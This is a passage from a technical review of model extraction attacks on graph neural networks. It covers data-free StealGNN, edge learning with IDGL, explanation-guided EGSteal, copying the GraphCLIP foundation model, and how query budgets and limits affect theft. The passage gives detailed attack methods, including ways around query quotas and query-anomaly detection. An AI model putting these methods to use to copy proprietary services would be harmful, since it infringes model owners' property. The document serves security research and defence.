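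Attacks 3 to 6 were run against a different target model, trained on only part of the graph, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of attacks 0 to 2. Querying the target added little for an attacker who already had a labelled shadow graph. Attacks 4 to 6 use the target's responses for roughly 10% of the nodes, but none of them improved on the fidelity of attack 3 by more than 2.2 points on any dataset.

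### Learning the missing edges

Attack 1 uses Learning Discrete Structures (LDS), which gives each possible edge a probability and adjusts the probabilities so that a GNN trained on the resulting graph classifies better. On all three datasets, this produced much higher fidelity than the 59%, 63% and 76% reached by an ordinary neural network that ignores edges.

Shen and colleagues also attack without edges, in two steps. They first connect each query node to the nodes with the most similar features, which gives a nearest-neighbour graph. They then refine this graph with iterative deep graph learning (IDGL), a method that Chen, Wu and Zaki published in 2020. IDGL scores each pair of nodes by a weighted cosine similarity:

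$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m} \cos(w_p \odot h_i,\; w_p \odot h_j)$$

The vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ describe the two nodes, each $w_p$ is a learned vector of weights on their entries, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. IDGL keeps high-scoring pairs as edges, runs a GNN on the new graph, and uses the resulting embeddings to score the pairs again. It trains the weights together with the GNN, so the edges adapt to the GNN's task.

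The three-node example shows why repetition helps. With features (4, 0) for A, (0, 2) for B and (2, 4) for C, the cosine similarity is 0 for A and B, 0.45 for A and C, and 0.89 for B and C. Connecting each node to its most similar node gives the edges A–C and B–C. Only B–C is in the real graph, and the real edge A–B is missing.

After one round of averaging over these guessed edges, the embeddings are (3, 2) for A, (1, 3) for B and (2, 2) for C. With equal weights, the similarity of A and B is now 0.79, so a threshold of, say, 0.7 would add the missing edge between them. The false edge between A and C also remains, with a similarity of 0.98. IDGL can therefore find edges that are not apparent from the raw features, but it can also reinforce a wrong guess.

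When the target model returned embeddings on Citeseer, the surrogate's accuracy was 87.9% with IDGL, 73.7% with the plain nearest-neighbour graph and 41.1% with random edges. Accuracy is so low with random edges because Citeseer has six classes and most of a node's random neighbours belong to other classes, so averaging over them mixes the classes.

Estimated edges do not always work this well, as the two-stage attack's failure on Amazon in Podhajski and colleagues' rerun showed.

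#### Why learned edges can beat real ones

Learned edges can be better for classification than real edges. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, attack 1 was more accurate than attack 0 on Citeseer (70.8% against 68.4%) and Pubmed (75.1% against 73.6%), although it had no real edges at all. (Attack 0 did have to make up some features.)

One reason is that real edges often connect nodes of different classes, as 26% do in the version of Citeseer that Zhao and colleagues use. LDS and IDGL choose edges that help classification, so they tend to leave out edges between classes.

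Real edges can also be scarce in the attacker's sample. Shen and colleagues include only the edges between query nodes in each query. A random 30% of the nodes contains both ends of only about 9% of the edges. On their version of Citeseer, that is about 480 edges for about 1,270 papers, so at least 300 papers have no neighbours. A nearest-neighbour graph gives every paper at least one neighbour.

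These advantages matter more for theft than for reconnaissance. In Wu and colleagues' set-up, the target computes its predictions over the real edges, including those that cause errors. A surrogate trained on cleaner edges may avoid some of these errors, and so match the target's predictions less often. Attack 1's fidelity was 3 to 9 points lower than attack 0's on all three datasets, including the two where attack 1 was more accurate.

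Learning edges from features also depends on homophily. *Model Extraction Without Graphs Structure* (2025) identifies homophily as the central factor in whether extraction succeeds when the attacker lacks the edges. If similar nodes rarely share an edge or a class, a graph that links similar nodes is a poor substitute for the real one.

#### The cost of predicting edges

Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A realistic model extraction attack against graph neural networks*, start from very few queried nodes and train an additional model to predict the missing edges between them. According to Zhao and colleagues, the paper reports a fidelity of 72.1% on Cora with 35 queries, or five per class. Zhao and colleagues' own version of the attack reached 62.0% at the benchmark's smallest budget.

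The edge model is slow to train. At the largest budget, the attack took 90 minutes on Cora and over 16 hours on Physics, using a data-centre graphics processor. The benchmark's version of attack 0 took 0.7 and 1.4 minutes. Attack 0 also made better copies, with a fidelity of 92.4% against 88.5% on Cora and 94.2% against 91.4% on Pubmed, so an attacker with that many answers has little reason to predict edges.

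### Queries made from noise

*Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced StealGNN, an attack that uses no real nodes or edges. A generator network creates the query graphs, and the target returns only a hard label for each node. The attacker needs to know how many features the target takes, which the service has to tell its clients anyway.

#### The generator

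The generator turns a vector of random numbers into a table of features, one row per node, with every value between −1 and 1. Zhuang and colleagues use 250 nodes per graph and test three ways of adding edges:

- No edges between nodes. Each node has only a self-loop, so it passes messages only to itself.
- Cosine edges. The generator connects two nodes if the cosine similarity of their features exceeds 0.1.
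- Learned edges. The generator stores a weight for every pair of nodes and makes the resulting table symmetric and non-negative. To train the weights, it sets some features to zero and asks a small GNN to restore them from the neighbours, which rewards edges that carry useful information.

The surrogate trains on the target's labels with cross-entropy, as in other attacks. In two of the three versions, the generator is trained to maximize that loss. The surrogate learns little from queries on which it already matches the target, so the generator should produce graphs on which the two models disagree.

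#### Three training signals

To improve a generated graph, the attacker needs to know how changing the graph's features or edges would affect the loss. But the loss depends on the target model, whose weights the attacker cannot see. The three attack types deal with this differently.

Type I estimates the gradient by sending slightly altered graphs to the target. For a random direction $u$ and a small step $\varepsilon$, the estimate is

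$$\hat{\nabla}_G L = \frac{d\,\big(L(G + \varepsilon u) - L(G)\big)}{\varepsilon}\,u$$

where $L$ is the generator's loss and $d$ is the number of values in the graph that can change. Zhuang and colleagues average the estimates from two random directions. On Cora, the features alone have 250 × 1,433 = 358,250 values, so two directions give a very noisy estimate.

Hard labels cause a further problem for Type I, because a small change to the graph usually leaves every label the same. When that happens, the whole difference in loss comes from the surrogate. Zhuang and colleagues soften the labels by giving the other classes a small probability, but a softened label still changes only when the original label does. Type I therefore often uses extra queries to estimate roughly what the attacker could calculate exactly from the surrogate.

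Type II treats the target's labels as fixed and computes the gradient through the surrogate alone. The surrogate should become a better guide to which graphs are informative as it comes to resemble the target.

Type III trains two surrogates and rewards the generator for graphs on which their probabilities differ. Computing this reward requires no queries to the target. If the surrogates predict different classes for a node, at least one prediction must differ from the target's, so training on the target's label will correct it. The final stolen model averages the two surrogates' probabilities.

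#### How well the copies matched

The table shows fidelity, in percent, when a GCN surrogate copied a GCN target. The attacks in the last two columns are both Type III.

| Dataset | Real training data | Untrained generator | Learned edges | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 92.8 | 81.8 | 93.8 | 93.4 |
| Pubmed | 97.9 | 76.5 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Computers | 87.3 | 63.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 85.9 | 68.6 | 80.8 | 81.2 |

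On Cora, invented graphs worked as well as real data. On the other datasets, they lowered fidelity by about 3 to 5 points. OGBN-Arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers and 40 classes, is by far the largest of these. The attack type made little difference. With learned edges on Cora, the three types scored between 93.7% and 94.0%.

The comparison with real data may make the synthetic attack look better than it is. Zhuang and colleagues say the baseline used the real training data, and Cora's training set has only 140 labelled nodes, 20 per class. If the baseline received outputs only for those nodes, it had far fewer outputs to learn from than the synthetic attack did.

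Extraction with isolated nodes worked almost as well as extraction with learned edges. This makes sense for a GCN, as it did for the linear GNN, because the surrogate already has the rule for mixing neighbours built in. But isolated nodes cannot reveal a GAT's learned attention weights. On Computers, where nodes have 37 neighbours on average, learned edges raised fidelity to GAT targets from 79.1% to 84.7%. They also raised fidelity to GraphSAGE targets by about five points.

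Zhuang and colleagues report that extraction gets much worse when the threshold for cosine edges exceeds 0.11, because hardly any edges remain. This is hard to reconcile with the success of their attack with no edges at all on the same datasets.

It is also unclear how much training the generator helps. Trained generators beat untrained ones by 12 to 20 points in the table, but the reported learning rate is one millionth, with two updates in each of 100 rounds. The optimiser, Adam, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate per update, so each weight would change by about 0.0002 in total. That change seems unlikely to explain the gain. The learning rate may be a misprint, or the untrained baseline may differ in some other way.

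StealGNN also copied models that predict whether two nodes share an edge. For GCN targets, the best surrogates matched the target's accuracy on Cora and Pubmed but fell about six points short on Computers. *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions* (2025) studies the same problem for recommender systems and notes that surrogates can overfit to generated data.

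#### How many queries the attack needs

Zhuang and colleagues use 100 queries, but each query is a graph of 250 nodes. The attacker therefore receives 25,000 labels, about ten times the number of papers in their version of Cora.

The real number may be higher, because the published algorithm appears to use several graphs per round. Each round updates the generator twice and the surrogate five times. Type III needs the target's labels only for the surrogate's updates, which could all share one graph per round, or 100 in total. Type II also needs labels for both generator updates, which raises the total to 300. Type I adds two altered graphs to each generator update, which raises it to 700. If the attacker generates a new graph for every surrogate update, as the algorithm seems to specify, the totals are 500 for Type III, 700 for Type II and 1,100 for Type I.

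The attack also needs a service that accepts graphs from its clients, so it would not work against an endpoint that looks up stored nodes, such as the Neptune service described earlier. Even a service that accepts graphs could easily notice the negative features in these queries on Cora, whose real word features are never negative. An attacker could round the invented features to 0 and 1, but this would reduce fidelity by an unknown amount.

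### The benchmark's results without real data

In GraphIP-Bench, Zhao and colleagues vary how much real data the attacker holds. The table shows mean fidelity over the seven homophilic graphs and five query budgets. MEA0 to MEA2 are versions of Wu and colleagues' attacks 0 to 2. CEGA chooses which nodes to query partly by how central they are in the graph. The three DFEA attacks generate their own queries in every setting.

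| Attack | Features and edges | Features only | Edges only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEA0 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 85.2 | 19.6 |
| MEA1 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 19.0 |
| MEA2 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| CEGA | 83.1 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Guan and colleagues' attack | 76.7 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| DFEA_I | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| DFEA_II | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| DFEA_III | 89.8 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

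MEA0 appears to depend heavily on real data, and two of the three data-free attacks appear to outperform its best result. But some of the detailed results suggest that the benchmark's settings do not always control what the attacker receives.

#### What MEA0's collapse means

Without real data, MEA0 and MEA1 learned almost nothing. On Pubmed, MEA1 had an accuracy of 41.3% and a macro F1 of 19.5% at every budget. If a surrogate puts every node in one class that makes up a share $p$ of the test set, and there are $C$ classes, its macro F1 is

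$$\frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

With $p = 0.413$ and three classes, this gives 19.5%, which matches the reported value. MEA0's scores on Pubmed fit the same formula at most budgets. Its mean fidelity of 19.6% therefore mostly reflects how often the targets predict whichever class the surrogate ended up predicting. This implementation fails without real inputs, but the result doesn't show how much an attacker could learn with better invented ones.

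#### Signs that the settings did not take effect

Removing only features or only edges had almost no effect on any attack. MEA1 is supposed to learn edges from features, so it should fail when the attacker has only edges. Yet on Cora, at each of the five budgets, its accuracy had the same mean and standard deviation to one decimal place whether the attacker had features, edges or both.

MEA2's results are even harder to explain, because Wu and colleagues' original attack 2 needs every edge in the target's graph, yet MEA2 did just as well with neither edges nor features. At the largest budget, its fidelity in all four settings was 94.8% on Cora, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and 96.8% on Pubmed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

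Zhao and colleagues suggest that some attacks are insensitive to the settings by design. For instance, CEGA can rank nodes in a synthetic graph, and Guan and colleagues' attack rebuilds the edges itself. This could explain similar scores, but MEA2 relies on real edges and its scores were identical. More likely, the code still gave MEA2 the real graph when the setting was "neither".

The same problem probably explains MEA0's results on OGBN-Arxiv, where its scores hardly change between full data and none. On seven smaller graphs, the attack learned almost nothing from invented inputs, and a much larger graph with 40 classes gives no obvious help to an attacker who cannot see any of it. Zhao and colleagues added OGBN-Arxiv when they extended the original seven-graph protocol, so those runs may have handled the no-data setting differently. Checking the code or logging the submitted inputs would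 show whether they did. Until then, these scores are not evidence that models trained on large graphs are easier to copy without data.

#### The data-free variants

DFEA_I and DFEA_III have mean fidelities of 88% and 90%, but DFEA_II's is 73%. Much of DFEA_II's shortfall comes from the two product graphs, Computers and Photo. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DFEA_II on Computers with ten random seeds, three surrogates predicted the same class for every node at the smallest budget, and six did at the largest. On Cora, however, DFEA_II reached 96.8% fidelity at the largest budget.

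These attacks are named after Zhuang and colleagues' three types, but they work differently. DFEA_I learns from the target's probabilities, whereas all the original attacks use hard labels. DFEA_III penalises disagreement between its two surrogates, while the original Type III rewards a generator for causing it. None of the three DFEA attacks estimates the target's gradients.

The benchmark's comparison with the original results also wrongly describes two of Zhuang and colleagues' scores as coming from real graphs, when they come from invented nodes with only self-loops. Both papers report agreement of 93% to 97% on Cora, which is encouraging for data-free extraction but does not replicate StealGNN. The evidence for StealGNN itself still comes from Zhuang and colleagues' own experiments.

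## Graph-level predictions, explanations and pretrained graph models

Some services classify whole graphs. For example, a chemist may want to know whether a molecule, represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, is toxic. A graph classifier passes messages between nodes as a node classifier does. It then merges all the node embeddings into one vector, a step called pooling, and the head classifies that vector.

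### What pooling hides from the attacker

The simplest pooling takes the mean of the node embeddings. In the three-node example A–B–C, the embeddings after two rounds are (2, 1.5), (1.67, 2) and (1.5, 2.5), and their mean is (1.72, 2). The same head as before turns this mean into scores of 1.72, 2 and −0.28, and a posterior of (0.407, 0.538, 0.055). This single posterior puts the whole graph in class 2, whereas a node classifier would have returned three posteriors, with A in class 1 and the other two nodes in class 2.

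The attacker therefore gets far fewer predictions from the same amount of data. NCI1, a set of 4,110 chemical compounds labelled by their activity against lung cancer cells, contains 122,747 atoms, so a graph classifier returns one prediction for about every 30 atoms.

For a linear GNN with mean pooling, each posterior still gives one equation per class after the first. The attacker only has to average the smoothed features over the graph:

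$$\ln \frac{p_i}{p_C} = \bar{x} \cdot (w_i - w_C), \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} \tilde{x}_v$$

NCI1 has 37 features and two classes. Posteriors for 37 molecules would therefore determine such a model, apart from any bias term, if the molecules' averages were linearly independent.

Graph classification also makes it easier for the attacker to obtain the full input behind a prediction. A molecule has no neighbours outside itself, so anyone who knows its structure has every feature and edge that the prediction depends on.

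### Copying from hard labels and a few real graphs

The first attack on graph classifiers came from Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stealing Attack against Graph Classification with Authenticity, Uncertainty and Diversity*. Their attacker receives only hard labels and holds 10% of the real graphs, or 1% for the largest dataset. To get more queries, the attacker alters these graphs in two ways:

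- The attacker exchanges a connected patch of about 10% of a graph's nodes with a patch from another real graph. The PageRank algorithm scores the nodes' importance, so that important nodes replace important ones.
- The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to find edges whose addition or removal would make the surrogate less certain of the class. The attacker changes only a few of them, and stops early if statistics such as the number of triangles shift too much.

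These limits keep the altered graphs realistic. Realism matters because a service may treat unusual queries differently, as the defence for graph classifiers in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* does.

Each of the 20 rounds produces one new graph per real graph, so the attacker sends 21 queries per real graph in total. The table gives fidelity, in percent, for GraphSAGE targets and surrogates.

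| Dataset | Classes | Real graphs held | Real graphs only | With random graphs | With altered graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 6 | about 60 | 43.5 | 51.9 | 69.4 |
| COIL-DEL (graphs made from images) | 100 | about 390 | 22.8 | 49.7 | 66.1 |
| NCI1 | 2 | about 410 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 96.2 |
| TRIANGLES (counting triangles) | 10 | about 450 | 34.7 | 47.5 | 63.2 |

The two alterations add 9 to 18 points over random graphs, which are the fairest comparison because both attacks send the same number of queries. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models are harder to steal when their task has more classes, but the number of classes is not the only factor. For GIN targets, fidelity was lower on ENZYMES (60.0%) than on COIL-DEL (71.3%), which has far more classes but also gave the attacker more real graphs.

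This attacker needs less data than those in most node-classification studies, but the main experiments assume the attacker knows the target's architecture. Knowing the architecture mattered much more here than it did for Shen and colleagues. On COIL-DEL, fidelity to a GraphSAGE target fell from 66.2% with a GraphSAGE surrogate to 33.4% with GIN and 28.7% with GCN. The choice of surrogate mattered much less for GCN targets, where fidelity was between 64% and 72% for all three.

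In their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues ran six attacks on ENZYMES and PROTEINS, another set of protein graphs. Five of the six had a fidelity of 85% to 93% on ENZYMES and 90% to 98% on PROTEINS. The ENZYMES result is weak evidence that the attacks can steal a useful model, because the target's accuracy was only 24.8% and random guessing among six classes would give about 17%. In a separate test, they attacked a larger, watermarked GraphSAGE target, and median fidelity on ENZYMES was only 37.5%, so the high figures probably depend on the weak target.

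### What an explanation gives away

Clients who use a model to choose drug candidates may want to know which atoms led to a prediction. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* studies services that return an importance score for every node along with the predicted class. In the main experiments, the scores come from a method called Graph-CAM:

$$E_v = \sum_k w_k^c\, h_{v,k}$$

Here $h_{v,k}$ is the $k$-th number in node $v$'s embedding before pooling, and $w_k^c$ is the head's weight on that number for the predicted class $c$. In the three-node example, the predicted class is 2 and the head's score for that class is the embedding's second number, so the importance scores are 1.5 for A, 2 for B and 2.5 for C.

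Their mean is 2, the graph's score for class 2 before the softmax. With mean pooling, Graph-CAM thus splits the class score into the contributions of individual nodes, which reveals much of what pooling hid. It also reveals the level of the score, which a posterior does not. If the GNN is linear, each atom gives an equation for the class's weights, $\tilde{x}_v \cdot w_c = E_v$, although atoms with the same smoothed features give the same equation.

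#### Training on predictions and explanations together

The attack in the paper, EGSteal, uses only the order of the scores, because different models and explanation methods produce scores on different scales. The surrogate computes its own Graph-CAM scores $E'$, and the loss for a pair of nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathcal{R} = -r_{ij}\ln\sigma(E'_i - E'_j) - (1 - r_{ij})\ln\big(1 - \sigma(E'_i - E'_j)\big)$$

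where $r_{ij}$ is 1 if the target ranks $i$ above $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the example, the target ranks C above A. If the surrogate scores C at 1.8 and A at 2, the loss is 0.80. If it scores them at 2.5 and 1.5, the loss falls to 0.31. EGSteal averages this over all pairs of nodes, 435 of them in a molecule with 30 atoms, and adds the result, with an adjustable weight, to the usual cross-entropy on the predicted class.

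The attacker can also use explanations to make extra training graphs without new queries. They delete some of the least important atoms or change their bonds, and keep the target's original prediction as the label. This assumes that the explanation correctly identifies which atoms don't affect the prediction.

#### How much explanations add

The experiments split each of seven molecule datasets into 40% for the target, 40% for the attacker and 20% for testing. The attacker usually queries the target with 30% of their share, or about 490 molecules on NCI1. The six baselines are plain teacher-student training, three adapted node-classification attacks and two methods from earlier work on explanations. All methods get the same number of queries. The table shows results for GIN targets, with fidelity in percent. Rank correlation measures agreement on the order of the nodes, where 1 means the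 same order and 0 means no relation.

| Dataset | Fidelity: plain baseline | Fidelity: best baseline | Fidelity: EGSteal | Rank correlation: best baseline → EGSteal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 76.2 | 80.4 | 87.8 | 0.19 → 0.42 |
| NCI109 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 86.0 | 0.15 → 0.36 |
| AIDS | 87.7 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 0.37 → 0.63 |
| Mutagenicity | 80.7 | 85.1 | 88.8 | 0.29 → 0.45 |

EGSteal's fidelity is 6 to 12 points above the plain baseline and 4 to 9 points above the best one. The gain is much smaller for GCN targets. On NCI1, EGSteal reached 85.9% against 85.4% for the plain baseline, and on Mutagenicity its 92.1% was below the 93.7% of the adapted two-stage attack. (Some baseline figures are suspect. One method's results on AIDS are the same for GIN, GCN and GAT targets, probably because of a copying error.)

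The gain also depends on which explanation method the service uses. The next table gives EGSteal's fidelity gain over the plain baseline, in points, for GIN targets. GNNExplainer searches for a small subgraph that accounts for the prediction, while PGExplainer trains a separate network to score edges.

| Service's method | NCI1 | NCI109 | AIDS | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-CAM | 11.6 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
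| Grad-CAM | 10.3 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Plain gradients | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GNNExplainer | 2.3 | 3.4 | −1.2 | 1.7 |
| PGExplainer | 2.1 | 3.6 | −1.6 | 1.9 |

Grad-CAM resembles Graph-CAM because, with mean pooling and a linear head, its scores are the Graph-CAM scores divided by the number of nodes, with negative values set to zero. This preserves the order of the positive scores but makes all the negative ones tie. EGSteal sets $r_{ij}$ to 0 for a tie, which trains the surrogate to rank $j$ higher even though the two scores are equal. These ties might explain the poor result on Mutagenicity.

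Under the threat model, the attacker does not know the service's explanation method, but the large gains occur only when that method is the same as the surrogate's or close to it. Compared with attacks on node classification, this attack therefore needs a service that returns a score for every node, and it works well only if the attacker knows the type of explanation used. Unlike the two-stage attack, it does not need true labels.

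Fidelity is a poor measure on the HIV dataset because few of its molecules are active. Every method scored between 95% and 98%. The adapted two-stage attack reached 97.56% with a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that its surrogates labelled every molecule inactive. AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, is more informative. Random guessing would score 50%. The target scored 79%, EGSteal 66% and the baselines 56% to 63%, so the explanations helped EGSteal, but none of the surrogates ranked molecules well.

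### Pretrained models that handle new graphs

*StolenEncoder* (2022) calls services that return embeddings "Encoder as a Service" and reports that methods for stealing classifiers worked less well on image encoders. The closest equivalent for graphs is a graph foundation model, pretrained on many graphs so that it can work on new ones.

Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, attacked GraphCLIP, a publicly released model of this kind. Its graph encoder has 128 million trainable parameters and pools the subgraph around a node into one embedding. Its text encoder, a public language model, turns sentences into embeddings of the same length. GraphCLIP's developers used a contrastive loss to train the graph encoder to place each subgraph's embedding close to that of its written summary, and left the text encoder unchanged.

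To classify a node, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a paper about deep learning", and chooses the class whose sentence embedding is most similar to the node's embedding. Suppose the node's embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and the sentence embeddings for two classes are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The similarities are 0.80 and 0.96, so the user assigns the node to the second class. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled nodes from the new graph.

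An attacker who obtains embeddings from an ordinary node classifier still needs a classification head to turn them into predictions. In GraphCLIP, the text encoder serves as the head, and the attacker can download it. Xu and colleagues therefore train only a smaller graph encoder, minimising the squared distance between its embeddings and the returned ones, much like the first stage of the attack by Shen and colleagues. The attacker needs no class labels and none of the private summaries.

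#### The six scenarios

The table shows results in percent for a GAT surrogate in five of the six scenarios, averaged over the test graphs, none of which were used to pretrain GraphCLIP.

| What the attacker queries | Test graphs | Accuracy: original → surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pretraining graphs | Seven, from several domains | 62.4 → 62.0 | 83.0 |
| Academic pretraining graphs only | Three academic and Wikipedia graphs | 68.0 → 69.0 | 85.8 |
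| 1,000 subgraphs from one academic graph | The same three | 68.0 → 67.3 | 82.9 |
| Pretraining graphs with most node features guessed | All seven | 62.4 → 61.7 | 84.2 |
| Three public graphs not used in pretraining | All seven | 62.4 → 60.4 | 78.6 |

In the remaining scenario, the attacker wants a copy for only one graph and queries 100 subgraphs from it. The resulting surrogates came close to GraphCLIP's accuracy and exceeded it on several graphs.

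The surrogates retained almost all of the original's accuracy but disagreed with it on about one node in six, so the attack is better suited to theft than to reconnaissance. (The paper's abstract reports an average accuracy loss of 0.15 points, but its detailed results give 0.44.) A small graph transformer, the same type of network as the original, reached a higher fidelity (85.8%) when trained on all the pretraining graphs, but its accuracy was only 58.1%.

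Xu and colleagues support the attack with a mathematical bound. Suppose the two encoders' embeddings differ by less than $\varepsilon$ on every queried node, and every new node lies within $\varepsilon$ of some queried node in both embedding spaces. The two embeddings of a new node then differ by less than $3\varepsilon$, and the models must choose the same class whenever the surrogate's similarity score for its top class exceeds its score for every other class by at least $6\varepsilon$. The measured fidelity shows that this condition often fails, with agreement as low as 74% on Ele-Photo, a product graph. Similar product categories probably have similar sentences, which would make the gaps between scores small.

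Fidelity was unexpectedly higher with guessed features than with real ones for all three types of surrogate, and the graph transformer's rose from 85.8% to 90.4%. The attacker knew the features of only 10% of the nodes in most graphs, and 1% in the largest, and filled in the rest with averages over neighbours. Guessed features can't contain more information than real ones, so the two runs probably differed in the number or variety of their queries.

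#### The cost of a copy

Pretraining GraphCLIP took 56 hours on a graphics processor. Training the GAT surrogate took 2.3 minutes, or 0.07% of that time, and training the graph transformer took five minutes. The attacker also doesn't have to produce the written summaries, but the comparison leaves out the price of the queries.

The resources this attack needs are hard to estimate. The five pretraining graphs contain 2.7 million nodes, and the surrogates trained for two passes in batches of 32. With one subgraph per node, training would take about 170,000 steps, and finishing in 2.3 minutes would require more than 1,200 steps per second, so the attack presumably used only a sample of the nodes. The results with 1,000 queries are better evidence that a model can be copied with few resources.

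#### Why embeddings matter more here

The random encoders that Podhajski and colleagues used against node classifiers need a trained head, so they would not work against a zero-shot classifier, which has none. A random encoder's vectors would be unrelated to the embeddings of the class sentences, so the attacker has to learn to reproduce the original model's node embeddings. A successful copy is also more useful than a copied node classifier, since it can classify nodes in many graphs, with classes that the attacker chooses later.

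The embeddings' contribution is less certain. Each node in these datasets comes with a text, such as a paper's abstract or a product review. An attacker could pass that text through the public text encoder, average the result with those of the node's neighbours, and compare the average with the class sentences, without querying the original model. The study does not include this control, and some of the agreement between the copy and the original may come from the text encoder they share.

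The attack relies on stronger access than most attacks on node classifiers. The service must return complete embeddings, and the attacker must have the same text encoder. As a defence, Xu and colleagues suggest returning only similarity scores, and they leave attacks on such a service to future work. The protection could be weak if clients can write their own class sentences. Each similarity is a linear equation in the node's embedding, and the attacker can compute the sentence's embedding. In the example above, the scores 0.80 and 0.96 give

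$$g_1 = 0.8, \qquad 0.6\,g_1 + 0.8\,g_2 = 0.96$$

and the solution is the hidden embedding, (0.8, 0.6). An embedding with $d$ numbers requires $d$ sentences with linearly independent embeddings, and scores at nearly full precision. A service with a fixed list of seven classes would reveal at most seven such equations per node.

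## How query limits affect the attack

A service can also use prices or a fixed quota to limit how many answers each client receives. Studies appear to differ widely on how many answers an attacker needs, partly because they count queries in different units.

### Units of a query budget

Papers measure the query budget in different units. Podhajski and colleagues (2025) count single nodes, Shen and colleagues use a percentage of the dataset, and Zhao and colleagues use a fraction of the test set. *CEGA* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) allows a number of nodes per class. Zhuang and colleagues count whole synthetic graphs in their data-free attack, StealGNN. For models that classify molecules, *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* varies the budget from 10% to 50% of the attacker's own molecules, or about 160 to 820 molecules on NCI1.

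The table converts the node-level budgets to Pubmed, which has 19,717 papers, three classes and a standard test set of 1,000. (Wang and colleagues did not use Pubmed, so the second row is only a conversion.)

| Unit | Budgets tested | Node answers on Pubmed |
|---|---|---|
| Single nodes | 5 to 50 | 5 to 50 |
| Nodes per class | 2 to 20 | 6 to 60 |
| Fraction of the test set | 5% to 100% | 50 to 1,000 |
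| Percentage of the dataset | 3% to 30% | about 590 to 5,900 |
| Synthetic graphs of 250 nodes | 100 | 25,000 |

StealGNN's 100 queries produce more node labels than the Pubmed graph has nodes. When Podhajski and colleagues limited StealGNN to 100 node labels, its fidelity was 55% on Physics and between 20% and 41% on four other graphs.

Even query limits stated in the same unit can allow very different numbers of queries on different graphs. Five percent of the test set is 50 papers on Cora, or about seven per class. On OGBN-Arxiv, whose official test set has about 48,600 papers, five percent is roughly 2,400, or 61 per class.

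### What one query carries

In Shen and colleagues' set-up, the attacker sends a node together with its neighbourhood and gets an answer about that node alone. On the Computers dataset, where nodes have 37 neighbours on average, 100 queries that include only immediate neighbours could cover up to 3,800 nodes. The attacker gets only 100 answers but can use the features of all these nodes to train the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues therefore point out that a query budget alone does not specify what information a graph attacker can use.

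The owner also has to decide what to limit. A limit on requests would hardly hinder an attacker who puts 250 nodes in each one, and a limit on distinct nodes would not stop one who sends the same node repeatedly with altered surroundings, as DeFazio and Ramesh's attacker did. Limiting the number of returned answers prevents both workarounds.

### How the copy improves with more answers

Shen and colleagues varied the size of the query graph on Pubmed from 3% to 27% of the nodes. With embeddings from a GraphSAGE target, this ninefold increase raised the surrogate's accuracy by only 3.1 points, from 83.9% to 87.0%. In most of their other comparisons, querying 3% of the nodes also worked nearly as well as querying more.

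In this experiment, each extra query node adds its true class and its edges to other query nodes, as well as another answer. At 3%, the query graph has about 40 edges, so at least 510 of its 590 nodes have no neighbours. At 27%, it has about 3,200 edges.

The attacker's labels probably explain much of the high starting point. Zhao and colleagues' GCN targets reached 78% on Pubmed with the standard training set of 60 labelled papers, while an attacker with a 3% budget has 590 labelled papers.

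The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues is more general. The table shows surrogate accuracy on Cora, in percent, when the attacker has real features and edges.

| Attack | 50 answers | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEA0 | 67.4 | 75.4 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| CEGA | 71.0 | 76.5 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Guan and colleagues' attack | 55.4 | 67.1 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| DFEA_III | 77.0 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 80.7 | 81.6 |

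MEA0's accuracy rises by 8 points when the number of answers goes from 50 to 100, but by less than one point from 500 to 1,000. With 250 answers, it matches the targets' average accuracy of 79.4%. On most of the benchmark's graphs, fidelity also rises steeply at first, then levels off at 25% to 50% of the test set.

Part of the plateau may come from how the benchmark implements the attacks. On AmazonRatings, a graph of products and their ratings, five of the six attacks based on Wu and colleagues' work end with the same mean fidelity (94.4%) and standard deviation (1.0 points). They probably become the same procedure once they query every available node, so differences between them can appear only at smaller budgets.

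#### Graphs without a clear plateau

Results on the Computers graph do not follow the usual curve. CEGA's fidelity there was 36% at the smallest budget and 54% at the largest, with standard deviations of 25 and 33 points. Zhao and colleagues blame the graph's density, which they think disrupts how CEGA selects nodes. But Wang and colleagues reached 90.8% on the same graph with 200 queries and a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so the benchmark's unstable targets on Computers are a more likely cause.

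On OGBN-Arxiv, which has 40 classes, MEA0's fidelity was about 77% at all five budgets. It may rise steeply only at budgets below the smallest one tested, which was already about 2,400 answers. The fidelity of MEA4, which also trains on a shadow graph, rose from 62% to 77%, with more than six points of that gain coming from the last doubling of the budget.

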